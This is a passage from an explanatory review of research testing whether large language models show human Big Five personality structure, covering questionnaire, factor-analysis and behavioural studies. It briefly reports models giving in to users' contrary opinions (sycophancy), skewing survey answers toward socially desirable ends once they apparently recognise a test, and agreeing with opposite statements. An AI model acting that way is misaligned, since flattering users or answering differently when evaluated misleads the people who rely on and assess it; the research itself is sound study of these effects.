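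The same applies when researchers put trait adjectives in the prompts. In one experiment in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (preprint 2023, journal version 2025), Gregory Serapio-García, Mustafa Safdari and colleagues used 104 adjectives, mostly adapted from Goldberg's markers, with qualifiers such as *a bit* or *extremely*, to set a trait at one of nine levels. The models then answered a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. Between the lowest and highest settings, the median scores of Google's Flan-PaLM 540B moved by 3.67 points on average, out of a possible 4. Scores on the other traits stayed fairly stable, so the models were not merely describing every character as better or worse overall.

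Serapio-García and colleagues also had models write social media posts from the same prompts, and used a separate program to rate the personality expressed in the posts. These ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at .67 on average, compared with .38 in an earlier study of people. The researchers conclude that the questionnaire measures personality levels inside the model that also appear in its behaviour. A simpler explanation is that a prompt describing an extremely talkative character changes both the questionnaire answers and the posts. People receive no such instruction before they fill in a questionnaire or write online, so their scores and posts should correlate less.

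### Characters with everyday biographies

In their main experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues described characters with short biographies instead of trait words. They took 50 biographies from an existing collection of dialogues, including one of a person who likes mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. They combined each biography with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options, which gave 1,250 answer sheets for each of 18 models. Each character therefore accounted for 25 of each model's sheets, with only the wording changed between them. The models answered each item separately, so an earlier answer could not influence a later one.

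For their main test, they checked whether scores for the same trait agreed across two questionnaires, the 300-item one and a 44-item one, rather than using factor analysis. They also required this agreement to exceed the correlations between different traits by an average of at least .40.

| Model | Correlation between scores for the same trait | Advantage over different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .51 |
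| GPT-4o | .90 | .48 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .82 | .39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .28 |
| Llama 2 70B, without post-training | .00 | −.02 |

Subtracting the second column from the first gives the average size of the correlations between different traits. It is .56 for GPT-3.5 and .39 even for Flan-PaLM 540B. The researchers could therefore infer a lot about a GPT-3.5 character's Conscientiousness score on one questionnaire from its Extraversion score on the other. This pattern would arise if the characters differed mainly in how favourably the model describes them.

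The last row of the table suggests that knowledge of words is not enough to produce the structure. Models without post-training represent trait words well, as the analyses of word vectors showed, yet their answers to one questionnaire were unrelated to their answers to the other. To produce coherent answer sheets, a model also has to follow the instruction, keep to the character and use the rating scale consistently. Post-training improves these skills, but it need not have given the model any traits of its own, since the character it played changed from sheet to sheet.

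Serapio-García and colleagues also compared the Big Five scores with questionnaires on emotions, aggression, values and creativity. In Flan-PaLM 540B, Conscientiousness correlated at .74 with valuing achievement. These comparisons can't distinguish a disposition from knowledge of what the words mean, because items about aggression mean nearly the opposite of items about Agreeableness. Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that the models succeed through the same mechanisms that help them with other tests of language understanding.

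The researchers considered factor analysis unsuitable for these data, partly because the same few characters recurred under different wordings, but they extracted five factors in a cautious exploratory analysis. More than 72 per cent of the 300 items loaded on the expected factor for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with less than 45 per cent for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The best models came close to the human pattern even though nobody had based the characters on the Big Five. This is stronger evidence of knowledge than the match in the story study. But the items came from Big Five questionnaires, and the researchers named each factor after the trait whose items loaded on it most.

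*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) used 100 biographies from the same collection and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat 70B answered the BFI-2 as each character, either with each item in a new conversation or with all items in one. In human data, the items for each trait load highly on one component and weakly on the rest. None of the three models reproduced this pattern cleanly in either setup.

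Sühr and colleagues then ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which fixes in advance which items belong to which factor and measures how well the observed correlations fit that structure. One measure of fit, the comparative fit index, has a maximum of 1, and .95 is a common threshold for good fit. For the five-factor model, the index was .53 to .58 for GPT-4, .29 to .32 for Llama 2 and .24 to .36 for GPT-3.5. It was .71 for people, who answered a different Big Five questionnaire. The language models fitted worse, but the human answers also missed the threshold, so poor fit alone cannot show that a respondent lacks the Big Five.

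The models did well on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the items of one scale go together. GPT-4 reached .92 with all items in one conversation, compared with .87 for people. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*,

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Cronbach's alpha uses only the items of a single scale. Suppose that all 60 items of the BFI-2, scored in the direction of their traits, correlated with one another at .5. Each twelve-item scale would then have an alpha of 6/6.5, or .92, but the answers would contain one general factor instead of five. Alpha can therefore be high for every trait even if a model doesn't distinguish between the traits.

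A high alpha can also come from the prompts. Molchanova and colleagues told four models to score high or low on a trait, then gave them that trait's items. The answers exceeded .85 on the reliability measures, which the researchers took as a sign that the answers were plausible. But an instruction that pushes every item of a scale up or down makes the items correlate. None of the four models consistently separated the high and low conditions across all five traits.

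Serapio-García and Sühr disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They tested different things, and GPT-3.5, which appears in both studies, shows how their results can be compatible. Its scores for the same trait agreed well across two questionnaires but overlapped heavily with its scores for other traits, which makes the traits harder to separate in a factor analysis. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that the longer questionnaire and the larger Flan-PaLM model may explain the rest of the disagreement.

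The biographies are also a problem for both studies. One of Sühr's characters is a vegan who works in marketing, practises yoga and meditates a lot. These details perhaps indicate something about openness and calm, but almost nothing about whether the person is tidy or argumentative. If the characters hardly differ in Conscientiousness, a Conscientiousness factor has little variation to summarise. Sühr and colleagues also had only 100 sheets for 60 items, few enough for chance correlations to distort the loadings. Their results show that the human factor model does not carry over to this combination of models, characters and questionnaire, but they are weaker evidence about what the models have learned.

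### The same prompt many times

Without a character to play, a model may fill in a questionnaire almost the same way each time. Sühr and colleagues also gave models the BFI-2 without biographies, and most items received the same answer every time, even when they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less probable words more often. They then fixed the answer to the first item at one of the five options and let the model answer the other 59. The first item is *Is outgoing, sociable*, so this amounted to telling the model how sociable it was. Llama 2's answers formed two components, and neither GPT model's answers formed the five components found in humans.

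In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo the same prompt 401 times each, varying only the temperature. The prompt contained the 60-item HEXACO and a 42-item questionnaire on traits such as sadism and entitlement. The HEXACO has six dimensions, five related to the Big Five plus Honesty-Humility. For comparison, 365 people in the United Kingdom answered the same items.

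GPT-4 Turbo gave identical answers to several items on every run, which made factor analysis impossible. With GPT-3.5, the six-factor model produced meaningless correlations above 1, and with GPT-4 it did not reach a solution. The human answers fitted the model only moderately (comparative fit index .75). An exploratory analysis found mostly sensible factors in the human answers, but the factors in the two GPT models mostly combined unrelated items. Peereboom and colleagues repeated the analysis at ten fixed temperatures and again found no sensible structure. They conclude that questionnaires designed for people do not measure the same traits in these models, and that the models may not have such traits at all.

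The second conclusion goes beyond the data. The rows are one model's repeated answers to one prompt, not answers from different people, and patterns between people can even be the opposite of patterns within one person. People who exercise a lot tend to have lower resting heart rates, but anyone's heart rate rises during exercise. A person who answered the HEXACO 401 times in a row would probably not reproduce the six factors either, but that would not mean the person had no personality.

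Peereboom and colleagues reply that even if a model resembles a single person, its scores should still be related in the expected directions. Higher Honesty-Humility should go with less sadism and entitlement, as it did in the human sample, where its correlations with the four darker traits ranged from −.33 to −.57. In GPT-3.5 they were about +.41. But the heart-rate example applies here too, since correlations within one respondent can differ in sign from correlations between respondents. The positive correlations still show that GPT-3.5's average scores can't be interpreted in the usual way.

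These results also limit the word-knowledge explanation. All three GPT models could presumably have identified *honest* and *deceitful* as opposites, but their answers did not vary along an honest-deceitful dimension from one run to the next. This corresponds to the noise row in the earlier six-adjective example.

### Agreement with opposite statements

Questionnaires contain reverse-worded items so that respondents who agree with everything do not get extreme scores. An Extraversion scale might include both *Is talkative* and *Tends to be quiet*. If answers run from 1 to 5, researchers usually subtract the answer to the reversed item from 6, so that high numbers mean Extraversion on both items.

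Sühr and colleagues gave language models a 50-item Big Five questionnaire without assigning them a character. They recoded the reversed items so that strong agreement counted as 1 instead of 5, then subtracted the average of those items from the average of the others. Someone who strongly agrees with every item scores 5 − 1 = 4, and someone who answers consistently scores about 0. Among about a million people who took the test online, the average was close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89 per cent of the people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. The models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite. Sühr and colleagues suspect that post-training is responsible, because the people who rate a model's answers may prefer answers that agree with them.

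If the tendency to agree varies between answer sheets, it can create a separate factor. Suppose a model answers 4 to both *talkative* and *quiet* on one sheet and 5 to both on the next. After *quiet* is reverse-scored, *talkative* rises from 4 to 5 while *quiet* falls from 2 to 1. Two items that should measure the same trait now move in opposite directions, as do all other pairs of oppositely worded items. The analysis then separates items by the direction of their wording instead of by trait.

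This may be what happened in the study by Peereboom and colleagues. They recoded the reversed items before the analysis, yet the first factor in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reversed items. Sühr and colleagues did not recode the reversed items for their components analysis, so opposite items should have loaded with opposite signs. Only GPT-4 showed any such separation, and it was limited.

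The Japanese study probably has the same problem. Zhao and colleagues describe recoding only for an initial test in which Mistral answered once without a character, but the signs of the loadings suggest that they recoded the items for the factor analysis too. The three items they give as typical of their Extraversion factor are all reversed: *Rarely feels excited or eager*, *Prefers to have others take charge* and *Tends to be quiet*. *Is full of energy*, which is not reversed, loaded on the Neuroticism factor. This fifth factor may therefore reflect the direction of the wording as much as Extraversion.

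Suh and colleagues avoided this difficulty because Llama never rated its agreement with anything. Their markers include both ends of each trait, and the researchers left the signs as they were. In the first component, all ten words for the extraverted end loaded positively and all ten for the introverted end loaded negatively.

### Which parts already contained the Big Five

All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so their results are not a guide to current ones. Lin's review for the 2027 volume of the *Annual Review of Psychology* still cites both Sühr and Peereboom as evidence that models violate the assumptions behind human questionnaires, but newer models may contradict themselves less. Serapio-García and colleagues found that among post-trained models, larger ones generally gave more reliable answers and kept the traits further apart, so better models should produce cleaner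 factors. The word-knowledge explanation also predicts this improvement, because a model that understands a character and a questionnaire better will match them more accurately. Repeating these experiments with a current chatbot would therefore do little to test that explanation.

A more informative experiment would use unselected adjectives and characters from real lives or fiction, and would have human readers rate the same characters. The characters could then not explain differences between the model's factors and the readers'. The table shows how much each experiment differed from this design. "Scoring labels" are the traits that researchers had already assigned to items or characters and then used to calculate scores or to name and test factors.

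| Experiment | What differed between answer sheets | Big Five in the words? | Big Five in the characters? | Big Five in the scoring labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 208 stories | Yes, 100 markers | Yes, five trait settings for each story | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | 120 one-line persona prompts | Yes, BFI-2 | Yes, each line was a Big Five item | Yes |
| Serapio-García and colleagues, trait adjectives | Trait settings and biographies | Yes, 300-item questionnaire | Yes, adjectives mostly adapted from markers | Yes |
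| Molchanova and colleagues | Instruction to score high or low | Yes, 44-item questionnaire | Yes, the tested trait | Yes |
| Serapio-García and colleagues, biographies only | 50 biographies in 25 wordings | Yes, two questionnaires | No | Yes |
| Sühr and colleagues, biographies | 100 biographies | Yes, BFI-2 | No | Yes |
| Sühr and colleagues, no biographies | Preset answer to the first item | Yes, BFI-2 | Only through the preset answer on sociability | Yes |
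| Peereboom and colleagues | About 400 repeated runs per model | Partly, through the six-factor HEXACO | No characters | Partly, through the HEXACO |

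## Comparing the questionnaire answers of many models

Researchers can give a questionnaire to many models without persona prompts, so that each row of the data is a different model rather than an invented character. This is the closest parallel to a sample of people. Because no prompt describes a character in terms of five traits, differences between the models' answers come from how the models were built and trained, or from chance.

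Models are less independent of one another than people are. Of the 50 models in one study described below, OpenAI made seven, and Anthropic and Google made six each. Models from the same company often share training text and post-training methods, so the answers of 50 models probably provide less information than the answers of 50 strangers would.

### A questionnaire adapted to language models

Many questionnaire items, such as *Leaves a mess, doesn't clean up*, make little sense for a chatbot, which has no room to tidy. Kim Zierahn and colleagues therefore began *Personality Without Persons* by assessing the content validity of five Big Five questionnaires, meaning how well the items suit what they are supposed to measure and who is answering. Items written for humans fell short, but items adapted for language models could reach an acceptable standard. The researchers then gave the best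 questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. This removes one reason to doubt a negative result, since unsuitable questions could have hidden a real structure.

Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the total variance in scores, so knowing which model produced a score says very little about what the score will be. That does not make the models identical. If the other 97 per cent were random variation between repeated answers, averaging *n* answers from each model would raise the share due to lasting differences to

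.03*n* / (1 + .03(*n* − 1))

which is 76 per cent for 100 answers. A small share can therefore still contain a structure, provided that researchers collect enough answers to see it.

The models that Zierahn and colleagues compared did not differ along five separate traits. Four of the five traits correlated with one another at .92 or more. If every one of these correlations were exactly .92, a single component would account for (1 + 3 × .92)/4, or 94 per cent, of the variance in the four traits. By comparison, Extraversion and Conscientiousness correlated at .21 in the human data that de Winter and colleagues used.

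Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models, which have had no post-training, with versions trained to follow instructions. The trained versions scored closer to the socially desirable end of the traits. Post-training is the likely cause, because the comparison is between variants of the same models. An equal shift in every model would leave the correlations between traits unchanged. The shift can make traits merge only if some models move further than others, or if the sample includes both base and trained models.

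### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

For *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Hubert Plisiecki, Sabina Siudaj and colleagues gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotions, thinking styles, values, relationships and well-being. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Each request contained one questionnaire item. Each model answered under three prompts: a neutral one that didn't specify who was answering, one that asked for a typical human's answers, and one that asked the model to answer as itself, using whatever in its own functioning came closest to the experience in question.

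The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, so that long questionnaires would not dominate, and analysed the table of 50 models by 45 scores. Under the neutral prompt, the first component explained 47.1 per cent of the variance and the second 12.0 per cent. If the 45 scores were unrelated, the largest component would explain about 8 per cent. The first component's correlation was above .5 in absolute value with 32 of the 45 questionnaires, including .95 with one on empathy and .93 with the HEXACO.

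Reducing each questionnaire to one score also means the study does not test the Big Five directly, because the BFI-2 contributed a single number instead of five. When the researchers analysed its 60 items separately, they kept 11 components, the largest of which explained 30.4 per cent of the variance. The number 11 deserves little trust because only 39 models had answered every item, and the same procedure kept 30 components for the HEXACO, the maximum possible with the 31 models that had complete answers. The study is good evidence of a large general dimension, but it does not establish how many smaller ones there are.

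A model's company does not predict its score on this component well, because models from the same company could be far apart. With 45 standardised scores, the component has a standard deviation of √(.471 × 45), or about 4.6. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, a gap of more than two and a half standard deviations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were even further apart.

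### What the large dimension measures

Plisiecki and colleagues suspected that the component partly reflects how readily a model attributes experiences to itself. Some models may agree that their emotions feel overwhelming when they are upset, while others decline to claim any emotions. But the items most closely tied to the component were mixed, and included statements about overwhelming emotions (.82) and rarely changing one's mind (.83), as well as *I consider the people I work with to be my friends* (.81).

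To test the idea, the researchers used the prompt that asked for a typical human's answers. A model that will not claim feelings of its own can still say what people usually feel, so models should disagree less under this prompt, especially on items about experience. For each item, Plisiecki and colleagues calculated

variance across models under the neutral prompt / variance across models when simulating a human

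The items with the highest ratios included ones on mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, and some on persistence and appearance. The researchers then averaged each model's neutral answers, giving more weight to items with higher ratios. This average correlated at .864 with the component.

That correlation is less conclusive than it looks, because both numbers come from the same neutral answers, and a dimension that affects answers to so many questionnaires will also affect most averages of them. The average also rises whenever a model tends to pick high numbers regardless of the items' content, so it may partly measure a tendency to agree.

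Human ratings of the items provide a more independent check. Three psychology interns who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, including how much inner life an item describes and how socially desirable it would be to agree with it. For the 289 items that could be matched, the researchers compared these ratings with each item's correlation with the component. Together, the six properties explained 22.1 per cent of the variance in those correlations. With the other properties held constant, inner life had a positive association (standardised coefficient .23) and social desirability a larger negative one (−.41). Models that score high on the component thus tend to endorse statements about inner experience, and to endorse socially desirable statements less than other models do.

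The 22.1 per cent measures how well the six properties predict which items go with the component, not how models differ, and nearly four fifths of the variation between items remains unexplained. Plisiecki and colleagues therefore call their interpretation partial. Their neutral prompt introduced the task as a psychometric questionnaire, which may also have encouraged desirable answers. In *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked*, an interview from Stanford's institute for AI research (HAI), Aadesh Salecha and Johannes Eichstaedt describe giving models a 100-question Big Five survey in batches of different sizes. With 20 questions in a batch, answers moved towards the desirable ends of the traits, and both researchers think the models had recognised the test.

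### Agreement regardless of content

Researchers can also use reverse-worded items to estimate how much of the difference between models comes from a habit of agreeing. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did this with a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, comparing 56 post-trained models with 20,993 people. They treated each answer as the sum of a trait, a bias towards one end of the scale and random error. Let θ be the respondent's trait level, *b* the bias and *m* the midpoint of the scale. Before any recoding, and ignoring error, the averages are

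forward-worded items: θ + *b*

reverse-worded items: 2*m* − θ + *b*

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, and the bias moves them in the same direction. Suppose a respondent answers 4 out of 5 to both *I worry about things* and *I keep my cool*. Half the difference between the answers is 0, so the estimated trait is at the midpoint of 3. Half their sum is 4, which is 1 above the midpoint, so the estimated bias is 1. A respondent who answers 5 and 1 has the highest possible trait estimate and an estimated bias of 0.

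Across respondents, the covariance of the two averages is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. If trait and bias are unrelated, the correlation is approximately

ρ = (variance of bias − variance of trait) / (variance of bias + variance of trait)

so the share of the differences that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2. Meyer and colleagues found negative correlations for every trait among people and positive ones among models:

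| Trait | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | +.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 |

Bias therefore accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of those between people. Five of the models gave the same number to every item, but the correlations stayed positive when these models were excluded. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. Ten proprietary models did better, matching the typical person on Agreeableness and Conscientiousness but not on the other traits.

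This bias is probably not the only reason traits merge, because reverse-scoring cancels most of it if a scale is balanced. The Neuroticism scale here had 33 forward-worded and 27 reverse-worded items, so only (33 − 27)/60, or a tenth, of a model's bias would remain in its score. An unbalanced questionnaire leaves much more of the bias in every scale, which can make unrelated traits rise and fall together. Reverse-scoring does not cancel differences in favourability, because a model that describes itself favourably will agree with *kind* and disagree with *cruel*.

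### Why knowing the words did not produce five factors

Hsu, Chou and Chen, in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, provide evidence that even small models know which traits go together in people, which counts against ignorance as an explanation for these results. They showed 14 models, both base and post-trained, the answers of 272 people on one psychological scale and had the models predict each person's answers on six others. The models reproduced the human pattern of correlations between scales but exaggerated it, even after the researchers corrected the human figures for measurement error.

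Four of the five traits merged in the answers that Zierahn and colleagues collected, even though language models share much of their vocabulary and can use it to describe how people differ. Knowing the words therefore did not guarantee five factors. As in the six-adjective example, the factors depend on what varies between answer sheets. Here, models apparently vary in how favourably they describe themselves, how readily they claim experiences and how much they tend to agree with any statement, and these differences need not follow the five traits.

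This limits how widely the circularity argument's fourth premise applies. Knowledge of trait words may be enough to produce five clear factors when a model plays varied characters, but it was not enough when models answered for themselves. Finding those factors between models would be stronger evidence than finding them between characters, because word knowledge alone is less likely to produce them. The result would still need to be checked against behaviour, since models could have learned different self-descriptions from text without acting on them.

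### Whether post-training left too little variation

Post-training may have made the models so alike that five factors have nothing to summarise. The 3 per cent figure supports this idea, and psychologists have a name for the problem. Restriction of range means that a sample contains only part of the usual variation in a characteristic, which weakens its correlations. If two words measure a trait with variance *v*, and each has error variance *e*, they correlate at

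*r* = *v* / (*v* + *e*)

When the trait variance *v* and the error variance *e* both equal 1, the correlation *r* is .5. If post-training cuts the trait variance to a quarter and leaves the error variance unchanged, *r* falls to .2. The eigenvalue for ten such words then drops from 5.5 to 2.8, and a small factor could disappear.

In *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, Peabody and Goldberg (1989) measured the effect in ratings of people. They used 57 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as *warm–cold*, chosen to represent common trait words. At Swarthmore College, 126 students rated themselves, someone they liked and someone they did not like. In Oregon, 157 students rated themselves. Each row in the factor analysis was a person being rated. The table gives the percentage of the total variance that each factor explained.

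| People rated | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Intellect | Emotional Stability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon students | 11 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 42 |
| Swarthmore students | 9 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| Liked acquaintances | 13 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 49 |
| Not-liked acquaintances | 11 | 15 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 48 |
| Liked and not-liked together | 23 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 58 |

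Peabody and Goldberg conclude that restricting the sample to similarly favourable people shrinks all the factors, Agreeableness most. But their figures for acquaintances show a large effect on Agreeableness and little effect on the other factors, and Emotional Stability was slightly larger in the restricted samples. When one sample included both kinds of acquaintance, the average correlation among 14 pairs of adjectives related to Agreeableness rose from .29 to .59. Correlations between these pairs and those for Emotional Stability rose from .16 to .36, which made Emotional Stability harder to distinguish from Agreeableness.

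The correlations of .92 between different traits look more like those in the sample that combined liked and not-liked people, where a large difference in favourability made separate traits correlate more strongly. If post-training had simply made all models similarly pleasant, their answers should resemble the restricted samples, with weaker correlations and a smaller Agreeableness factor.

Mixing base and post-trained models could have a similar effect. Suppose that half the models in a sample are base models, and that two traits are unrelated within each half. If post-training raises both traits by *d* standard deviations, the correlation across the whole sample is

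(*d*²/4) / (1 + *d*²/4)

A shift of two standard deviations produces a correlation of .5, but a correlation of .92 requires a shift of almost seven. Mixing can therefore contribute to the merging of traits but probably doesn't explain all of it. The models that Plisiecki and colleagues tested all appear to be post-trained, yet a dominant dimension still emerged.

Other evidence counts against a general lack of variation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that models' Big Five scores did not pile up at the top or bottom of the scale in any condition. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) reports statistically significant differences between models on every trait except Neuroticism. Those differences could still be a small share of the total variation, since significance only means that they exceed what chance would produce.

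The clearest counterexample is *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, in which Juan Manuel Contreras used items about chatbot behavior, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. He found five factors, none of them a Big Five trait, and they reappeared when he split the runs in half (congruences of .957 or higher). They also reappeared when he used only each model's average answers, so random variation between runs did not create them. But the congruence of one factor, Verbosity, fell to .611 when he left out OpenAI's four models. Even so, post-training had evidently left enough variation for some structure to appear.

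The objection may still hold in a narrower form, in which post-training reduced the differences between models on specific Big Five traits but left larger differences in agreement, favourability and claims of experience. Meyer and colleagues' finding that models clustered near the midpoint of every trait is consistent with this. But a model that gives the same answer to every item also scores at the midpoint, so the clustering may reflect how the models answered rather than what post-training did to their traits. All 56 models had undergone post-training, so the study cannot show how they answered before it.

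Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that companies train models both to be agreeable and to avoid presenting themselves as human, and that this training could produce the dimension in their results. They present this only as a hypothesis, and note that the large differences between models from the same company make it doubtful that anyone aims for a particular position on the dimension. They propose repeating the questionnaire on open models saved at successive stages of training, which would show whether the five traits were separate before post-training and merged afterwards. However, models from early stages might not give usable answers. The base version of Llama 2 did not in the experiments by Serapio-García and colleagues.

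A questionnaire's design can also limit favourability. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which the model chooses which of two statements fits it better. The statements concern different traits and are matched for desirability. Across nine post-trained models, this reduced socially desirable answering compared with ordinary rating scales. Giving such a test to hundreds of models could reveal smaller differences that favourability now hides. But the scoring needs care, because choosing one statement means rejecting another. If researchers simply counted choices, and every model's scores on five equally variable traits added up to the same total, the traits would correlate at −1/4 on average whatever the models were like.

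### Dispositions that these comparisons can miss

Models may have dispositions even though their answers lack the Big Five structure. Even a strong tendency, such as giving in when a user pushes back, would not produce a factor if all the models shared it. Post-training could create many shared tendencies, since companies often want the same qualities in an assistant.

Models may also differ in ways that Big Five questionnaires do not cover. Contreras collected 2,500 responses to everyday prompts and had people and other language models rate them. The human and model raters agreed fairly well on which models were more guarded, or more likely to refuse or be cautious (a correlation of .63). The models therefore differed in observable behavior, regardless of their questionnaire answers.

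The large component that Plisiecki and colleagues found may not be a trait either. Zierahn and colleagues list six features of a human trait. The component has one of these, because it differs between models, and perhaps part of another, because it summarises many scores. Plisiecki and colleagues did not examine whether it influences behaviour outside questionnaires. Consistency across situations is also doubtful, at least for models' self-descriptions in general. When Contreras measured the same tendencies with direct statements and with short scenarios, the models' rankings on the two were unrelated (average correlation −.07).

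A model's readiness to endorse *When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming* might count as a narrow disposition to answer questions about itself in a certain way. Plisiecki and colleagues point out that such answers do not establish that a model has the experiences it reports. A model could deny having feelings because its developer trained it to, and still write to users as warmly as a model that claims to have them.

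## Tests using behaviour, internal activations and training

Self-descriptions alone cannot settle what dispositions a model has. To separate the word-knowledge, learned-disposition and independent-structure explanations, researchers need evidence that the meanings of trait words could not produce on their own. They can record what a model does, examine its internal activity, or change what it learns. The three explanations predict different results:

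| Test | Word knowledge | Learned dispositions | Independent structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record choices without using trait words | Questionnaire answers do not predict choices | Choices that express the same trait rise and fall together, and answers predict them | Choices form stable groups that match no human trait |
| Hold similarity of meaning constant | Behaviour does not follow the meanings of trait words | Behaviour follows the meanings of trait words | Behaviour is consistent but does not follow the meanings |
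| Strengthen a trait inside the model | Self-descriptions and tone change, but choices may not | Choices change too, even where nothing mentions the trait | Some interventions change groups of choices that no trait word describes |
| Train one behaviour without naming its trait | Other behaviours belonging to the trait stay the same | Other behaviours belonging to the trait change too | Other behaviours change in groups that cut across traits |

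### Choices instead of self-descriptions

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared 12 post-trained models' self-reports with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. To measure risk-taking, they asked a model how many of 32 cards it would turn over, when good cards bring rewards and bad ones bring penalties. To measure sycophancy, they gave it a moral dilemma, then repeated it with a user's contrary opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answer. Other tasks measured stereotyping and how well a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Scoring these tasks doesn't require anyone to judge whether an answer sounds agreeable or bold.

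Research on people supplied the expected direction of each link, for example that more agreeable people give in more often. Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the expected direction, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the largest Qwen model, 82 per cent of links ran in the expected direction. GPT-4o reached 68 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64 per cent, which was not clearly better than chance.

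These results are less damaging than they look, because the rows for each model were repeated runs that differed only in the system prompt (a general instruction given before the task), the temperature and random variation. Even if a model gives in a lot overall, it need not give in more in the runs where it describes itself as slightly more agreeable than usual. The 401 repeated questionnaires of Peereboom and colleagues had the same weakness. Han and colleagues also pooled the runs of all 12 models, which brings in differences between models, but 12 is a small sample for comparing models.

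Their experiment with persona prompts is stronger, because the prompts created large differences between answer sheets. They used three different prompts to tell models to be agreeable, then tried to infer from the scores whether a model had received such a prompt. A one-standard-deviation rise in self-reported Agreeableness multiplied the odds that it had by at least 37, with the other traits held constant. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied those odds by 0.95 to 1.4. A persona prompt for self-control likewise changed the models' self-reports but had no reliable effect on how many cards they turned over.

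The word-knowledge explanation predicts this. However, an agreeable person can keep an opinion about a moral dilemma and express it politely, so sycophancy in one task may be a poor measure of Agreeableness. Measuring a broad trait takes many tasks. If tasks for a trait correlate at .1 with one another, one task has a reliability of .1, but the average of 20 has a reliability of about .69.

A model's choices can also depend on details unrelated to dispositions. Lin reports Oh and Demberg's finding that relabelling the options in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Scoring behaviour without trait words removes one source of error, but researchers still need several versions of each task to know that they are measuring more than a reaction to its format.

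### Everyday requests and disguised questions

Woojung Song, Dongmin Choi and colleagues examined behaviour closer to ordinary use in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They gave eight open models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 44 items and one with ten. They then took 104 real requests, such as questions about relationships, each with five ready-made responses, and calculated the probability each model assigned to each response. Earlier research had linked a response to a trait if people who scored high on the trait tended to say the response resembled their own thinking. A response could therefore count as agreeable without containing any word for Agreeableness.

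Each method ranked the five traits within each model. The two questionnaires produced similar rankings, with an average rank correlation of .77. The rankings based on response probabilities correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only .26 and .11. If two rankings of five traits were unrelated, their correlation would have a standard deviation of .5, and the average over eight independent models would have a standard deviation of about .18, so even .26 is hard to distinguish from no agreement.

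The questionnaire answers were also much more consistent than the response probabilities. The trait an item belonged to explained 49 per cent of the variance in a model's answers to the 44 items, compared with 9 per cent expected by chance. It explained no more of the variance in the response probabilities than chance would. Song and colleagues argue that a stable disposition should appear in both.

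Part of the difference may come from the measure. The probability of a response depends on its exact wording and falls with every added word, which can hide a preference for its content. The disagreement over rankings persisted when the researchers adjusted for length, but that adjustment doesn't remove other differences in wording. People's questionnaire scores did predict which responses they identified with, so the responses are related to the traits. But people judged whether a response resembled their thinking, not whether they would have written it in those exact words.

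In another experiment, Song and colleagues avoided this problem by rewriting the questionnaire items. The models could usually tell which trait an established item measures, so the new wording was meant to make the trait less obvious. For example, *is talkative* became *keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say*. A model whose answers reflect how talkative it is should agree with both versions or with neither.

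After the rewriting, the share of variance explained by the trait fell from 49 to 24 per cent, and it fell in all eight models. Subtracting the 9 per cent expected by chance leaves a drop from 40 to 15 per cent, so more than 60 per cent of the consistency above chance disappeared. The rewriting only partly disguised the trait, lowering the models' score for identifying it from .85 to .68 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the remaining consistency may still come from the models recognising the trait.

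This is the most direct evidence that recognisable wording helps produce the structure in models' answers. Its main weakness is that the rewritten items may measure the traits less well. For example, a talkative person may not keep talking after everyone else has run out of things to say. If people's answers to the original and rewritten items correlated strongly and were equally consistent, the drop in models would be hard to attribute to bad items.

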